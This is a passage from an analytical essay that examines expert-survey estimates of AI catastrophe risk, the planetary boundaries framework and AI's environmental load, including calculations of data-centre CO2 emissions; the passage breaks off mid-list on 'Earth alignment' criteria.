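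Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of ecological collapse. "Environmental harm" here refers to a cause, the development and operation of AI systems, with examples such as the energy use of data centres and the carbon footprint of hardware. The consequences are listed in a separate column called "Environmental damage". Under the highest-level instruction, an expert could have rated the cause as catastrophic because it would lead to $100 billion of losses. Conversely, an AI-designed pathogen that destroyed forests across a continent would belong under weapons and cyberattacks rather than environmental harm.

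In the comments that the researchers published, no expert described how data centres could devastate a continent by 2030. One cited land use, cooling water and strain on electricity grids. Another thought that natural disasters could make insurers' risk models unreliable, which is mainly a financial harm. A third expert expected only minor or moderate harm from AI at well-governed companies.

Another comment was that environmental risk is already severe without AI, and that AI adds significantly to it. The survey did not make clear whether experts should rate the whole problem or only AI's addition to it. For a global process such as climate change, the two ratings could differ widely. AI's measured share of the environmental load is also a separate question from what the panel believes about catastrophe.

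### The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion

In the financial column, severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic losses begin at $100 billion, so no level covers losses in between. Property damage has the same gap. One participant noticed it and asked which category to select.

The gap came from a late change. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, directly above the severe level. Six experts tested the survey by thinking aloud as they filled it in, and found this threshold too low. Some AI-related risks, including cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit to $100 billion and left the severe level unchanged. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to complete without making it much more precise.

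That is a reasonable defence of five levels, but it doesn't explain why the severe level didn't extend to $100 billion, which would have covered a $50 billion loss. An expert who expected such a loss instead had to round it up or down, and rounding up added to the estimated probability of catastrophe.

The period over which to add up losses is also unclear. In a comment on discrimination, one expert expected biased AI systems to cost more than $20 billion a year even with mitigations. One year's loss falls in the gap, but five years' losses total more than $100 billion. The question asked about harm "over the next 5 years", which suggests using the five-year total, although an expert who pictured one large event could have read it differently.

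The participant who asked about the gap also objected that the grid counts losses without subtracting gains. If a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each were unemployed for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even in a society that was flourishing because of AI. In a comment on AI that works less well for some groups, an expert raised a similar question about a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether those deaths should be compared with the outcome under the most plausible alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get.

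Saeri and colleagues concede the broader problem that harms on the same level of the grid may not be equally bad. Authoritarian lock-in shares a level with a million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million. They reply that any grid covering this many kinds of harm requires such judgements, that they used the best one they could find, and that a better one would need its own Delphi study. This is a fair defence of using the grid in a survey, but a law that borrowed it would adopt equivalences that Saeri and colleagues themselves regard as provisional.

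The concession matters more because experts were told to use the highest level reached in any of the ten columns. If they had averaged the columns, one overly lenient cell would have had a limited effect. Instead, the easiest cell to reach can decide the result, and for many risks that cell is probably financial loss. The grid also omits harm to individual animals and to AI systems, and the researchers say they probably undercounted such risks.

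### What the percentages measure

Saeri and colleagues describe the results as averages of subjective probabilities that "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A figure of 12% is therefore an average of the experts' judgements, not a forecast that 12 out of 100 similar periods would end in catastrophe. The researchers chose 10% as a convenient reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the grid could move a risk across that level.

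The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into one. Saeri and colleagues reject that kind of inference because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one participant gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it leads to other harms.

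The estimates may be too high. The participants study AI risk and have no established record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Some participants nominated themselves, and all rated the areas they work in, which may especially worry them. About 79% were from Europe or North America.

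Earlier forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the definition, since those forecasters considered 800 million deaths and their own panel considered 1 million. They also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, since 1.2% is within an order of magnitude of 12%. The platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of losses, which is a much lower threshold for deaths than the panel's but a higher one for money.

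The average also doesn't show how sharply experts disagreed about the likelihood of catastrophe, even though they tended to agree that the typical harm would be substantial. Saeri and colleagues set a formal standard for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not on severity.

The researchers also compare their results with limits on tolerable risk, citing guidelines from American agencies that manage dams. Under many such frameworks, they argue, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory action. This comparison relies on the numbers more than the researchers' own caveat allows. Engineers can examine a particular dam and estimate how it might fail, whereas this panel gave opinions on broad categories of risk. The survey is stronger evidence of which risks worry many specialists than of whether any of those risks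 exceeds a regulatory limit.

### Severity bands with a documented pathway

In another method, assessors show how the harm would come about. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies a technique that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Analysts of a nuclear plant trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and estimate the probability of each. For AI, assessors trace causal chains from a particular system's capabilities to effects on society and the biosphere.

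Assessors then place each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity. The bands are coarse, each spanning an order of magnitude, for example, because there is too little history of AI disasters to support exact probabilities. Experts using the MIT grid could give any whole percentage as a probability, but its severe level for deaths spans four orders of magnitude, from about 100 to 1 million, so a disaster with 200 deaths receives the same rating as one with 900,000.

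The larger difference is that Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, while comments were optional for the MIT panel. For environmental harm, a required pathway would show whether an assessor had in mind a drained aquifer, a rise in emissions or an insurance crisis. Other people could then check the steps, though the estimate could still be wrong because AI systems can behave in ways that nobody anticipated.

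### Harm that builds up across incidents

MIT also applies five severity levels to events that have already happened. Its AI Incident Tracker rates reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model assigns the ratings in 13 categories. Ten of the categories come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT reports that the model's ratings match a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other, but advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

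MIT's *Harm Severity* reported that only one incident in an earlier version of the tracker had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The panel gave environmental harm a 17% chance of catastrophe, but it was considering the combined effects of an industry over the next five years, whereas the tracker scores reported incidents one at a time. A data centre's daily electricity use may never produce an event that anyone would report as an incident. The tracker also records "negligible" when a report doesn't mention environmental harm, so a low score can mean that nobody checked for it.

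MIT acknowledges that ratings of individual incidents do not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. If 2,000 separate AI failures cost $60 million each, every one would be rated substantial on the MIT grid, two levels below catastrophic, but their combined cost of $120 billion would be enough for a catastrophic rating. Similarly, 20,000 incidents with 60 deaths each would kill 1.2 million people without any single incident being rated severe.

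An analyst could at least fix this for money and deaths by adding up the incidents. The environmental column has no units to add, so there is no way to tell from it how many cases of moderate, mostly reversible damage amount to the collapse of an ecosystem, or how many collapsed ecosystems amount to a devastated continent.

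## Planetary boundaries and how their limits are set

The environmental column of the MIT grid has no units, but Earth scientists have developed some that it could use. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the planetary boundaries framework, which covers nine processes that help keep the Earth stable, such as the climate and the flow of fresh water. A planetary boundary is a limit on human pressure on one of these processes, set on the cautious side of the estimated danger zone. People have exceeded seven of the nine limits, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's annual *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Yet most of the world's farms, hospitals and governments still function, so a breach is not the same as a global catastrophe.

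### From the Holocene to a number

The baseline is the Holocene, the more than 10,000 years since the last ice age, during which people developed farming and cities. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) uses its pre-industrial conditions as the reference for every boundary. One reason is that these conditions were stable. For about 9,000 years before the Industrial Revolution, the average global temperature varied by only about 0.5°C in either direction, and the annual growth of land plants varied by about 2%. The other reason is that no civilisation has experienced a different state of the planet.

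For each process, researchers then choose a control variable, the quantity they measure to track it. It should capture the main human influence at a planetary scale. Richardson and colleagues, for example, track land use by the area of forest that remains, because during the Holocene forests had a stronger link to the climate than any other type of land ecosystem.

The next step is to estimate the range over which further pressure makes the Earth increasingly likely to lose its Holocene-like state. Earlier versions of the framework called this range the "zone of uncertainty". Richardson and colleagues renamed it the "zone of increasing risk", because the evidence behind it now includes more than scientific uncertainty. They apply the precautionary principle and put the boundary at the lower end of the zone, where the risk starts to rise. Above the upper end the risk is high, although they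 concede that scientists cannot yet use theory to identify where rising risk becomes very high.

Most boundaries lie outside the Holocene range, because the Earth can absorb some disturbance. For example, the air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 before industrialisation, and the limit is 350 ppm.

### The nine processes and their latest values

The limits and 2023 values below come from Richardson and colleagues. The 2026 values come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive companion to the Planetary Health Check. The risk zones come from Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

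| Process | Control variable | Limit (2023) | Value in 2023 | Value in 2026 | Zone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 in the air (ppm) | 350 | 417 | 426 | High risk |
| | Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 2.91 | 3.1 | |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | Over 100 | 100 | High risk |
| | Plant growth that people appropriate (% of Holocene total) | 10 | 30 | 21 | |
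| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen that people fix (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 190 | 165 | High risk |
| | Phosphorus from fertiliser to farm soils (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 17.5 | 18.2 | |
| | Phosphorus from fresh water to the sea (million tonnes a year) | 11 | 22.6 | Not given | |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing (%) | 0 | Over the limit, no figure | Over the limit, no figure | High risk |
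| Land-system change | Original forest remaining (%) | At least 75 | 60 | 64 | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed rivers, lakes or groundwater (%) | 10.2 | 18.2 | 22.6 | Increasing risk |
| | Land with disturbed water supply for plants (%) | 11.1 | 15.8 | 22 | |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface water | At least 2.75 | 2.8 | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.06 | Within limit |
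| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | At least 276 | 284.6 | 286 | Within limit |

Globaïa gives only one phosphorus value for 2026 and does not specify the flow, but it is closest to the earlier figure for fertiliser.

The limit for the extinction rate is 10 extinctions per million species-years. With an estimated 8 million species of plants and animals, that would allow about 80 extinctions a year, while a rate of 100 means about 800. Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from the mineral aragonite, which is harder when aragonite saturation is lower.

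Novel entities are substances that would not exist without people, such as plastics and synthetic chemicals. Their control variable is unusual because it measures what people have tested rather than the state of the planet. Whether a chemical exceeds the limit depends on whether it has passed adequate tests, even if the tests missed a harm or the untested chemical is harmless. Richardson and colleagues could not put a number on the upper end of the risk zone for this process, although the 2026 assessment classes the process as high risk.

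Global averages can also hide regional problems. Aerosols are within the global limit, which is based on the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, but Down To Earth reports regional breaches, including one in South Asia.

### From three breaches to seven

According to *Analysis of the Scale of Global Human Needs and Opportunities*, the researchers found in 2009 that people had exceeded three limits: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The 2015 update found four exceeded, which *Environmental footprint family to address local to planetary sustainability* lists as climate change, biosphere integrity, biogeochemical flows and land-system change. Freshwater change and novel entities brought the total to six in 2023, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports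 that the same seven remain over their limits in 2026, all at their highest recorded levels.

Part of this increase reflects changes in the framework. The 2023 edition was the first to propose limits for every component, and it tracked freshwater change, whereas the 2009 edition tracked freshwater use. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns that each edition rescales its values, so a number can change because of revised science rather than a change in the planet.

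Several differences between the 2023 and 2026 values in the table are unlikely to reflect real changes. They would mean that people cut their share of plant growth from 30% to 21% and increased the world's forest from 60% to 64% of its original area, yet the 2026 assessment found that all seven breaches were getting worse. The 2026 ocean value of 2.85 is better than the 2023 value and above the 2023 limit of 2.75, but it counts as a breach, so the limit must have risen above 2.85. The 2023 limit was 80% of the pre-industrial saturation, then estimated at 3.44. If the 80% rule still applies, the pre-industrial estimate must now be above 3.56.

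The number of processes could change too. Su, Rockström, Chen and colleagues (2026) have proposed limits for the cryosphere, the Earth's ice, snow and frozen ground. By their measure, sea ice covers 16.5 million square kilometres, below the proposed minimum of 19.8 million, and permafrost has warmed to −5.8°C, above the proposed maximum of −6.6°C. In *Integrating the ocean into the Planetary Boundaries framework*, Pezner supports adding another process, the loss of oxygen from oceans and lakes. Adding the cryosphere alone would change the count of crossed boundaries from seven of nine to eight of ten without any new damage to the planet.

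### Climate: 350 ppm and radiative forcing

Richardson and colleagues put the zone of increasing risk for CO2 between 350 and 450 ppm. This corresponds to roughly 1°C to 2°C of warming if other greenhouse gases and pollutants follow mainstream scenarios. They set the boundary at the lower end, about 1°C, which is stricter than the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target. In their view, 1.5°C already carries a substantial risk of large, irreversible changes, and the Earth could pass some tipping points at even lower temperatures.

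At 426 ppm, the concentration is about three-quarters of the way through the zone. Temperature is less far along. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, a little over a third of the way from 1°C to 2°C. It was rising by 0.27°C per decade, and at that rate would reach 2°C in about 23 years.

The second control variable is radiative forcing, the change people have made to the balance between energy reaching the Earth and energy leaving it. It includes the effects of methane and other pollutants as well as CO2. The boundary is 1.0 watt per square metre and the risk zone ends at 1.5, so the 2026 value of 3.1 is about twice the upper end. This puts climate change in the high-risk zone even though CO2 has not reached 450 ppm.

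For CO2 alone, the forcing limit is stricter than the concentration limit. A standard approximation for the forcing from CO2 is 5.35 × ln(*C*/280), where *C* is the concentration in ppm. At the CO2 limit of 350 ppm, this gives about 1.2 watts per square metre, which is above the forcing limit of 1.0. A world at the CO2 limit would therefore exceed the forcing limit, unless something else, such as pollution that reflects sunlight, offset part of the warming.

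### Freshwater: how much land is outside its historical range

Researchers divide fresh water into "blue water", which is in rivers, lakes and underground stores, and "green water", which is available to plants. They split the world's land into cells and work out how much the water in each cell varied before industrialisation. A cell counts as disturbed if it becomes drier or wetter than that range. The control variable for fresh water is the share of land that is disturbed.

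Even before industrialisation, some land was outside its usual range at any given time. The median share was 9.4% of land for blue water and 9.8% for green water. The boundaries are 10.2% for blue water and 11.1% for green water, the 95th percentiles of the pre-industrial shares, which were exceeded only about 5% of the time.

Before industrialisation, blue water was typically disturbed on about 9.4% of the world's land. The limit is 10.2%. Richardson and colleagues put the disturbed share at 18.2%, and the 2026 figure is 22.6%.

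The freshwater limit is based on the statistics of past conditions, whereas the 350 ppm limit rests on evidence about what further warming could do. Breaching the freshwater limit is therefore strong evidence that the water cycle has become abnormal, but weaker evidence that it has become dangerous. Even the upper end of the risk zone, at 50% of land, is provisional. The measure also gives a disturbed river in an empty region the same weight as one of equal extent that supplies a large city. Su and colleagues use a similar statistical method for the cryosphere, setting limits at the edge of the Holocene range.

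### What a breach means

Richardson and colleagues state that the boundaries are not predictions of a sudden shift in the planet's state at the limit itself. The Irish Times' *First planetary health check issues Earth red alert* (2024) likewise reports that a breach means entering a territory of rising risk rather than drastic change overnight.

The climate boundary lies at about 1°C of warming, far below the 4°C that Willis and colleagues associated with a possible global catastrophe. A country could accept both figures, because the boundary gives early warning by marking where the danger begins, while 4°C marks where it might become a catastrophe.

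Serious harm can still occur in the risk zone. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84% of the world's coral reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, according to We Don't Have Time. Breaches can also make one another worse. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that exceeding one of the two limits they call "core boundaries", climate and the biosphere, may make the risk from the other rise more steeply. For example, forests and soils absorb part of the CO2 that people emit, but heat, drought and fire can turn them into sources of it.

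Some breaches can be reversed. The ozone layer has been recovering since governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it, although Down To Earth reports that the recovery has slowed. But extinction is permanent, and some changes to ice sheets may be irreversible on any timescale that matters to people now alive.

### Baum and Handoh's two boundaries

*Managing and mitigating future public health risks* finds that researchers on planetary boundaries and on global catastrophic risk still tend not to engage with each other's work. Baum and Handoh (2014) tried to combine the two fields in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, with a framework called Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature. They describe global catastrophic risk as the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation or of human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom and Cirkovic's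 usage.

Baum and Handoh's first change was to make the probabilities explicit. In *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2014), Baum points out that keeping atmospheric carbon dioxide below 350 ppm makes it likely, but not certain, that the world will avoid a dangerous threshold such as the collapse of an ice sheet. He and Handoh propose that policymakers first choose an acceptable probability of crossing the threshold, then calculate the boundary from it.

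Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold lies between 350 and 450 ppm and that every value in that range is equally likely. Given this same evidence, a society willing to accept a 5% chance of crossing the threshold would set the limit at 355 ppm, while one willing to accept a 20% chance would set it at 370 ppm.

The second change was to add a boundary for human systems. Planetary boundaries concern thresholds in nature, while research on global catastrophic risk concerns large losses of human well-being. Baum and Handoh argue that neither field specifies the impacts precisely. They would set one threshold for nature and another for humanity, each with a boundary at a safe distance from it. They would define a global catastrophe as the crossing of humanity's threshold.

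Crossing the planetary boundary for phosphorus could be a catastrophe for nature but perhaps not for humanity. Phosphorus from fertiliser washes into waterways and lowers the oxygen in the water, and in the worst case large parts of the ocean would lose their oxygen and most of their life. Baum thinks this probably cannot happen for thousands of years, and that civilisation might manage even without any seafood. Conversely, an engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of the world's population without pushing any control variable over its limit.

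*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022), a paper on disaster risk reduction, also treats catastrophic risk and the crossing of planetary boundaries as separate. Its four scenarios combine high or low catastrophic risk with boundaries that people have or have not crossed. Only the "Stable Earth" scenario does not harm the achievement of global targets.

Baum and Handoh call their definition of global catastrophe "theoretically precise", but it is not yet precise in practice. Scientists have no control variable for the viability of civilisation that they can measure as they measure CO2 in the air, and nobody has located the threshold. Baum and Handoh leave to future research whether a catastrophe for nature would also cause one for humanity, which matters a great deal if planetary boundaries are to be used to define catastrophe.

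### Do all nine processes have a global threshold?

CO2 mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a global total makes physical sense. A global total is harder to justify for land or fresh water, where most of the damage is local. A dam in Brazil, for example, does not dry up a river in Spain. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, raised this problem in *Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, a review of the evidence that described the hypothesis as positing "nine hard, global biophysical limits to human development". According to Discover, the institute concluded that the framework was a "misleading guide to global environmental management".

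Richardson and colleagues answer part of this objection. They do not claim that every limit marks a hard threshold, and where the evidence is regional, they combine it to judge how damage in many regions affects the whole Earth system. But if a process has no global threshold, its limit depends more on expert judgement about how much regional damage is too much.

The biodiversity limit has been the most contested. The 2015 framework used an index that compares the abundance of wild species with their abundance in a largely undisturbed state. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* notes that the threshold could lie anywhere from 30% to 90% of the original number of individuals, a range too wide to be much use for policy. Much of the world's land was already below 90%, the cautious end of that range, yet most ecosystems had not stopped functioning,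 so either the damage takes time to appear or the limit was too strict.

In 2017 Montoya and co-authors published a critique of the framework, particularly its biodiversity boundary. The framework's researchers replied in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017) that the critics seemed to have relied on secondary sources and had repeated old misrepresentations. They called the critique "vitriolic" but agreed with many of its points about local and regional biodiversity. That agreement does not settle the main dispute, because species loss can be serious in every region without there being a single global point at which the biosphere fails.

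Richardson and colleagues later dropped the index, explaining that its link to the functioning of the Earth system was poorly understood and that it depended on expert estimates unavailable for many regions. They replaced it with the share of plant growth that people appropriate, which is easier to calculate and has a clearer physical meaning. They kept the extinction rate as the measure of genetic diversity, but acknowledged that it is hard to apply.

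### Who chooses the limits, and whom they protect

Even a well-measured limit depends on what people want to protect. An early phosphorus boundary for the oceans allowed discharge at ten times the pre-industrial rate, which was more than three times the rate at the time. *Reconsideration of the planetary boundary for phosphorus* objected that this did not account for lakes and rivers, where excess phosphorus causes harmful growth of algae, and calculated separate limits from water-quality targets. The later framework has one limit for phosphorus reaching the sea and another for fertiliser on farmland.

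Choosing the cautious end of a risk zone is also partly a value judgement. Research can help estimate how the risk rises between 350 and 450 ppm, but it cannot determine how much risk people should accept. Richardson and colleagues say they apply the precautionary principle. In *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, Biermann and Kim (2020) are concerned with who makes such choices. *Critical review of the planetary-boundary approach*, Utrecht University's summary of their review, objects that experts and professors decide the operating space of humankind, "not the people" who have to live within it.

 

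Their other complaint is about distribution. A single global limit on nitrogen does not distinguish a country that has overused fertiliser for decades from one whose farmers can barely afford any. According to Utrecht University, Biermann and Kim consider talk of global limits unjust given past colonialism and overconsumption in the global North. They argue that the framework will not gain the political support it needs until its proponents distance themselves from that approach and from rule by experts.

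*Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, published in 2023, addresses part of this criticism. It calculates one set of limits to keep the Earth system stable and another to minimise people's exposure to significant harm, then applies whichever is stricter. For climate, the "safe" limit is about 1.5°C of warming, according to Altiorem's *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, and the "just" limit is lower, because many people suffer serious harm before the planet as a whole becomes unstable. The just limit is also the stricter one for aerosols. The study found that people had exceeded seven of the eight limits it quantified globally, a separate count from the seven of nine in the Planetary Health Check. They had also exceeded at least two regional limits in over half of the world's land area.

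These limits bring the framework closer to measuring harm to people. The researchers say that reducing exposure to harm is necessary but not sufficient for justice, and a limit on total warming does not determine which countries should cut their emissions. Experts also chose the new limits, so Biermann and Kim's objection about who decides still applies.

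## Planetary boundaries applied to AI

A planetary boundary limits the combined pressure of everyone on Earth, and AI is one of many sources of that pressure. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed using the boundaries to steer AI, and one wants governments to consider a high-risk label for systems that could threaten the planet's stability. To apply such a rule, a regulator would need to know how much AI adds to the pressure on each boundary and how much it may add.

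AI affects the planetary boundaries in three ways. Building and running it takes electricity, water and minerals. People use it in work that harms or protects nature, such as finding oil or monitoring forests. Chemists can also use it to design substances that have never existed. Only the first is easy to measure, and many of these researchers suspect it matters less than the second.

### Electricity, water and hardware

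Developers train and run most AI models in data centres. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts of power, while a very large one built for AI can draw more than 100 megawatts, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

Data centres also need water to cool their servers. The power stations that supply them use more, because thermal and nuclear plants need cooling and water evaporates at hydropower dams. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, expect AI to raise water use in many regions, including some where water is already scarce. They also warn that discarded processors and servers can leak lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier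 AI* (2026) also covers the damage from mining rare earths, clearing land and manufacturing the hardware.

Water use is hard to translate into the freshwater boundary. That boundary tracks the share of land where freshwater conditions are outside their normal range, so the effect of a million litres depends on where a company withdraws it. The same withdrawal might leave a large river within its range but dry up a desert stream. Losing the stream could ruin the people who relied on it, but would barely change the global figure.

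### One year of data centres in parts per million

The climate boundary is easier to work with, because a tonne of CO2 has much the same effect wherever it comes from. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh. The IEA puts average emissions from the world's electricity at 435 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, falling to 360 grams in 2030. Multiplying electricity use by emissions per kilowatt-hour gives the data centres' emissions. Dividing those by 7.8 billion tonnes, the approximate weight of one part per million (ppm) of CO2 in the atmosphere, converts them into the boundary's units.

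| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 435 g | 360 g |
| CO2 emitted | 211 million tonnes | 342 million tonnes |
| Addition to the atmosphere | 0.027 ppm | 0.044 ppm |
| Addition as a share of the current overshoot | 0.036% | 0.058% |

The 2026 CO2 concentration of 426 ppm exceeds the limit of 350 ppm by 76 ppm. At their 2025 rate of emissions, data centres would take about 2,800 years to add that much, and longer in practice because oceans and plants absorb roughly half of the CO2 that people emit.

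Data centres handle email, video, banking and much else besides AI, but growth rates allow a rough upper limit on the share of their electricity demand that comes from AI-focused centres. Enlit, an energy trade outlet, reports from IEA figures that electricity demand from all data centres grew by 17% in 2025 and demand from AI-focused ones by 50%. The 17% rise comes to about 70 TWh. If AI-focused centres accounted for all of it, their demand rose from about 140 TWh to 210 TWh, or 43% of the total. That is the most their share could have been unless demand from other data centres fell. At the average carbon intensity, 210 TWh would mean about 92 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.012 ppm. This limit does not cover AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

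Larosa's *Governing the Twin Transition for a Planet-Compatible Future* cites a projection that AI data centres in the United States alone will emit 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year between 2024 and 2030. That is the same order of magnitude as the worldwide upper limit.

The calculation uses the global average for emissions per unit of electricity, although data centres cluster in a few large economies whose grids may be cleaner or dirtier. It also leaves out emissions from making servers and buildings. Correcting for either is unlikely to raise 0.027 ppm to a large fraction of 76 ppm.

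### What people use AI for

*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate about AI and the environment focuses on AI's own footprint and its green applications, and neglects the harm from other applications. Oil and gas companies, for example, use AI to model reservoirs and run equipment remotely. Industry analysis cited in the paper suggests that AI and other digital tools can cut production costs by 10% to 20%. Cheaper extraction can lower the price of oil, and people then burn more of it.

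Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so a single field of 500 million barrels would eventually release about 215 million tonnes, slightly more than all data centres emitted in 2025. It is unclear how much of this should be attributed to an AI model that helped to find the field, since geologists might have found it anyway a few years later.

AI can also relieve pressure on the boundaries. Better forecasts of wind and sunshine help grid operators use more renewable power, and more precise use of fertiliser would reduce the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus into rivers. Kunkel and colleagues cite a study that examined 25 environmental targets among the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and found that AI could help with 93% of them. The figure does not measure how much AI has helped.

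Gains in efficiency can be offset by the rebound effect, in which cheaper or more efficient production leads people to consume more. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* gives the example of smarter logistics, which may reduce the emissions from each delivery but encourage more deliveries. If emissions per delivery fell by 20%, a 25% rise in deliveries would cancel the saving, and a larger rise would increase total emissions.

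AI's electricity use shows a similar pattern. Enlit reports that the power needed for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If the tenfold fall held across the industry, those centres did at least 15 times as much work as in 2024, measured in tasks of the same kind. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the rise to more users and more energy-intensive uses, so not all of the growth in demand can be a rebound from lower costs.

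AI's largest potential effect on the environment is through economic growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that if AI led to explosive growth, as some forecasters predict, the extra production would probably outweigh any improvement in efficiency and could be catastrophic for the environment. Their argument depends on two disputed premises: that growth on this scale will happen and that economies cannot separate output from environmental damage quickly enough. Other economists they cite expect AI to add only a few percent to world output over a decade.

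### New substances designed with AI

The boundary for novel entities allows no release of untested substances, whether a chemist or an AI model designed them. AI could speed up design and so increase the number of substances awaiting tests.

Suppose companies release 1,000 new substances a year and laboratories can test 800 of them, leaving 20% untested. If AI doubled the number of releases and laboratories still tested only 800, the untested share would rise to 60%, even if the new substances were no more dangerous on average than the old ones. AI could also lower the untested share by helping with testing or suggesting safer substitutes.

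Research on AI and planetary boundaries has tended to emphasise the benefits of new materials. Larosa points to better solar panels and to laboratory-made inputs that could reduce the need for mining. These are reasonable hopes, but a material that eases pressure on the climate boundary can still breach the boundary for novel entities if companies sell it untested.

### Is AI's load too small to matter?

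A sceptic could accept every figure above and still conclude that planetary boundaries are the wrong tool for AI. Data centres accounted for 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025, and the IEA expects about 3% in 2030. Even ten times the 2025 consumption would add only 0.27 ppm of CO2 to the atmosphere a year if the grid got no cleaner. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that global power-sector emissions fell by 0.9% that year, so the growth of data centres did not prevent an overall decline. To offset the emissions from every data centre's electricity, AI would need to prevent only 211 million tonnes elsewhere.

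One reply is that almost every emitter could make the same excuse. Carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm because of a very large number of sources, most of them small, and a limit cannot hold if each source is exempt for being small. A wind farm that supplies a new data centre also cannot replace a coal plant, so even where power-sector emissions are falling, they might have fallen further without the extra demand. Local effects can also be much larger than the global average. Larosa puts data centres at up to 20% of electricity demand in Ireland and 25% in Virginia.

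The claim that AI's benefits will offset its environmental load needs evidence that people are using the beneficial applications. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the IEA's finding that adoption is growing more slowly than AI's energy use. Policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which over 80% of studies portrayed AI's environmental impact as positive, but most of those studies looked at particular problems and left out effects on the wider economy. Galaz and colleagues call AI's long-term effect on emissions contested, and IEA (2025) concludes that it depends on how people use AI.

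Pressure on one planetary boundary is also difficult to offset by reducing pressure on another. Reducing fertiliser runoff does not refill an aquifer, and the framework does not specify how large a cut in phosphorus would compensate for a given loss of groundwater.

The sceptic has the stronger argument on direct CO2 emissions. Data-centre electricity use adds to the pressure on a limit that people have already exceeded, but these figures do not suggest that it could cause a planetary catastrophe by itself. They also make it hard to read the MIT panel's 17% chance of catastrophe from environmental harm as a forecast about CO2 from data centres. The case for concern rests mainly on how people use AI. The effects of that use could be far larger, whether harmful or beneficial, but they are measured much less well.

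### What researchers ask of governments and companies

The idea of "Earth alignment" borrows from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, define it as developing and using AI to "promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". They set three criteria for strong alignment:

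- AI helps to speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least does not obstruct it.
- People have fair access to AI for sustainability, and power does not become concentrated.
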